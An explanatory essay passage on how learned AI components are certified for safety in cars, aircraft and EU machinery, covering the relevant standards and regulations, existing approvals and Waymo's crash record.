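Yang and Wang argue that a run-time monitor such as FAME offers a path to certification under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. A separate monitor that triggers a safe state is a familiar safety mechanism, but FAME's detection rate is not the diagnostic coverage that ISO 26262 requires.

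*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as extending the principles of ISO 26262 to systems in which the driver is no longer the safety fallback. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) notes that UL 4600, an American standard, covers autonomous vehicles, including their machine learning. Developers who follow UL 4600 write a safety case for the whole vehicle. The standard lists topics the case must address, from perception to maintenance, but leaves the developer to choose and defend the evidence. An assessor can use the list to find gaps in the argument, but a complete argument may still be wrong.

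In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle or system before it can be sold, and neither document grants that approval. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reporting from vehicles in service.

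### Aviation

Aviation authorities traditionally expect developers to trace every piece of critical software to a requirement, which is difficult with learned parameters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed learning assurance, in which developers justify the data, the training process and the trained model. In its 2024 guidance, EASA covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been drafting a process standard for aeronautical AI.

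The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The rules that an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy are still the aviation rules.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

A warehouse robot sold in Europe will come under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction published in July 2023 changed the date from 14 January.

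The regulation requires third-party assessment of certain safety components, including those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. It is unclear whether this phrase covers a network whose parameters are frozen before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog, argues that it does, because the capability that learning produced matters, not when the learning took place.

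This reading makes sense as safety policy, since a frozen network can miss a crouching worker just as a changing one can. The opposite reading, which excludes frozen networks, is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", but it has an odd result. The functional-safety classification permits only frozen networks in safety functions, so the compulsory assessment would apply mainly to designs that the classification already rules out. Until an authority settles the question, a manufacturer of a learned person-detector would be unwise to plan on avoiding the assessment.

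The July 2026 regulation also changed which law contains the detailed AI requirements. Machinery had been subject both to its own rules and directly to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act to show conformity.

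In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers without specific legal safeguards for up to two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. In their example, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or something else was at fault. They argue that voluntary standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

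EUROGIP replies, in effect, that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full, and that the legislators meant to reorganise the AI obligations, not remove them. It concedes that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Both points are fair. A forklift maker will still have to sell a safe machine in 2027, but if it keeps poor records of what the AI did, inspectors will have less specific law to cite.

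The new law also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to the European Union's explanation, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience. This definition would normally cover a learned person-detector but not a learned planner. However, people may rely on a system in ways its provider's stated intention does not cover. If a supplier sells a camera for "traffic optimisation" and the warehouse operator then raises the robots' speed because the camera seems to find people reliably, the stated purpose no longer describes how the camera is used.

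### What existing approvals cover

Certificates exist for systems with learned components, but a given certificate may cover a vehicle function, a computer or a laboratory, so a buyer has to check which.

| Approval | Given by | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, 2021 | KBA, the German vehicle authority | Automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, under UN Regulation 157 | A separate integrity level for any neural network in the car |
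| NVIDIA DriveOS 6.0, announced in 2025 | TÜV SÜD, a German certification body | An operating system, assessed against the strictest level in ISO 26262 | Whether a network running on it detects people |
| NVIDIA's AI Systems Inspection Lab | ANAB, an American accreditation body | The laboratory's competence to carry out inspections | Whether any particular robot is safe |

Drive Pilot is the clearest case of a complete function being approved. The authority accepted it for specified roads and speeds, with a driver who must be ready to take over when prompted. The approval doesn't show that the system's perception would be acceptable in a warehouse, or even on a city street.

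The two NVIDIA examples belong to Halos, a safety programme that the company started for vehicles and has extended to robots. It includes chips, software, development tools and the inspection laboratory. These are useful to a robot manufacturer because a certified processor can detect its own memory errors, and a certified operating system can prevent a faulty program from overwriting the speed cap. But if the camera network misses a crouching worker, the processor and operating system will still run the network's calculation as programmed and will not detect the mistake.

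Claims about sensors sold for detecting people need the same care. "SIL 2 AI camera" could mean at least three things. It could mean that the camera's electronics meet SIL 2, so that a broken pixel array leads to a stop. It could also mean that its developers followed a process suitable for SIL 2, or that the complete function, detecting a person of a given size within a given distance and time, meets SIL 2. Only the last would let the robot rely on the camera in place of a scanner.

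Some products could combine these. A depth camera might use a geometric rule to stop the robot whenever anything enters a zone, and use a network only to label the object as a person or a pallet. A certificate for the geometric stop would be valid but would not cover the labels. An assessor can usually determine what is covered by reading the exact safety function on the certificate and the restrictions in the safety manual. If the manual excludes people who are crouching, partly hidden or wearing dark clothes, any certification of the network does not cover a warehouse where people may do so.

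Certified conventional sensors may also become easier to find. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that builders of mobile machinery lack complex sensors developed to IEC 61508, such as 3D lidars, and that edition 3 of the standard begins to address how these builders can use equipment developed for cars. Such sensors would help a robot designer cover the space above the scanner's plane without relying on a network.

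### Keeping AI outside the safety function

Many engineers would keep learned components out of safety functions altogether. Their best argument is that the assessor can examine a scanner, a brake circuit and a short program using existing methods, and the developers can retrain the planner without reopening the assessment. If the planner is really at level D, nobody has to decide whether it is in Class II or Class III.

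Christian Agrell, who directs the AI research programme at the certification company DNV, makes a related case in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing", 2026). He argues that society can't wait for AI to become error-free or fully predictable. If an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and chooses a dangerous course, the rest of the system has to detect the error and intervene. Industrial companies are already looking for such designs. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi to add AI-based controllers safely to industrial robots.

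An AI system can affect a safety function without being part of it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* places its own AI system at level D. The system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators, while an independent shutdown system with conventional logic provides the safety function. But if a wrong prediction leads the operators to believe that a leak is harmless, they may leave it until the shutdown system has to act. The AI would then have changed the demand on that system, which is ISO/IEC's example of level C.

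The main objection is that conventional sensors cannot detect some hazards, such as a red light. Restricting the machine's speed and surroundings is often a good answer to this in a warehouse, where the operator controls the floor, the lights and who comes in, but it is much less effective on a public road.

Excluding a network that is usually right also has drawbacks, but keeping it at level C avoids most of them. The assessor must still check that the network cannot make the situation worse, for instance by releasing the brakes.

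### Admitting AI with additional requirements

The case for allowing a learned component in a safety function is strongest where excluding it would leave a hazard with no protection. Suppose a robot must avoid loads whose outlines a lidar cannot distinguish from the racks behind them. If a network detects 99% of these loads and everything else stays the same, it prevents most of the collisions. A rule that does not count this as risk reduction may lead the manufacturer to leave the network out.

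The lower integrity levels are also easier to reach than they appear from the figures for continuous operation. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, IEC 61508 sets the target as a probability of failure on each demand, and SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. A good network might well achieve that for a rare and narrowly defined hazard, and testers could gather the evidence in a reasonable time.

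A low failure rate in tests would not be enough for an assessor, because IEC 61508 also requires protection against systematic failures. Nobody yet knows how to convert the quality of a training set into a grade for systematic capability. Anton Alexeev, writing for Gofore, expects AI in safety-critical applications to be ready at about the same time as a reliable app for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He adds that it is still unclear how much statistical testing such algorithms need.

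Assessors accept conventional software without a measured failure rate, but engineers have decades of experience with the evidence used to assess it. Supporters could more fairly cite this precedent if TS 22440 had been in use for ten years and investigators had studied the accidents that followed.

For now, the argument supports learned safety functions with narrow tasks, low integrity levels and frozen parameters. It gives much less support to using a learned camera system as the only protection for people around a robot that runs all day. Such a robot may meet a person every minute, and even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

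### Judging the whole system by its record

Robotaxi operators mostly take a third approach, arguing that their vehicles are safe with a safety case for the complete system and statistics from the road. They can point out that passengers and pedestrians care about crashes rather than the class of a network. Road data also include combinations of weather, traffic and human behaviour that nobody had listed.

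Waymo reports that its cars drove 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 80% fewer crashes causing any injury. The company estimates the human rate from crash records in the cities where it operates, and adjusts it for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

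Errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to account for these differences. But Waymo's own researchers chose the method, and the adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate. The software also changed during those miles, so the total describes a series of versions rather than the one now on the road. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over that distance would be expected to result in about 1.5 deaths, which is too few for a useful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

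Crash statistics also omit harm such as the delays to emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut. An operator can add such events to its safety case, but someone has to recognise them as hazards and decide what rate is acceptable.

A more basic objection is that operators get the evidence only after exposing people to the risk. Operators reply that they start with safety drivers, small areas and low speeds, and expand as the record improves. This is reasonable if something other than that record keeps the early stages safe. A safety driver does this for a robotaxi, much as the scanner does for the warehouse robot while its fleet gathers data about the camera network.

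The approach transfers best to machines that resemble one another and work in similar places. A robotaxi company owns its fleet, controls the software and receives data from every car. A robot manufacturer may sell ten machines to each of a hundred warehouses with different racks, lighting and uniforms, and may never learn of most near misses. Its assessor would have little reason to accept the average record of ninety-nine warehouses as evidence about the hundredth unless the manufacturer could show which differences between the warehouses affect the camera network.
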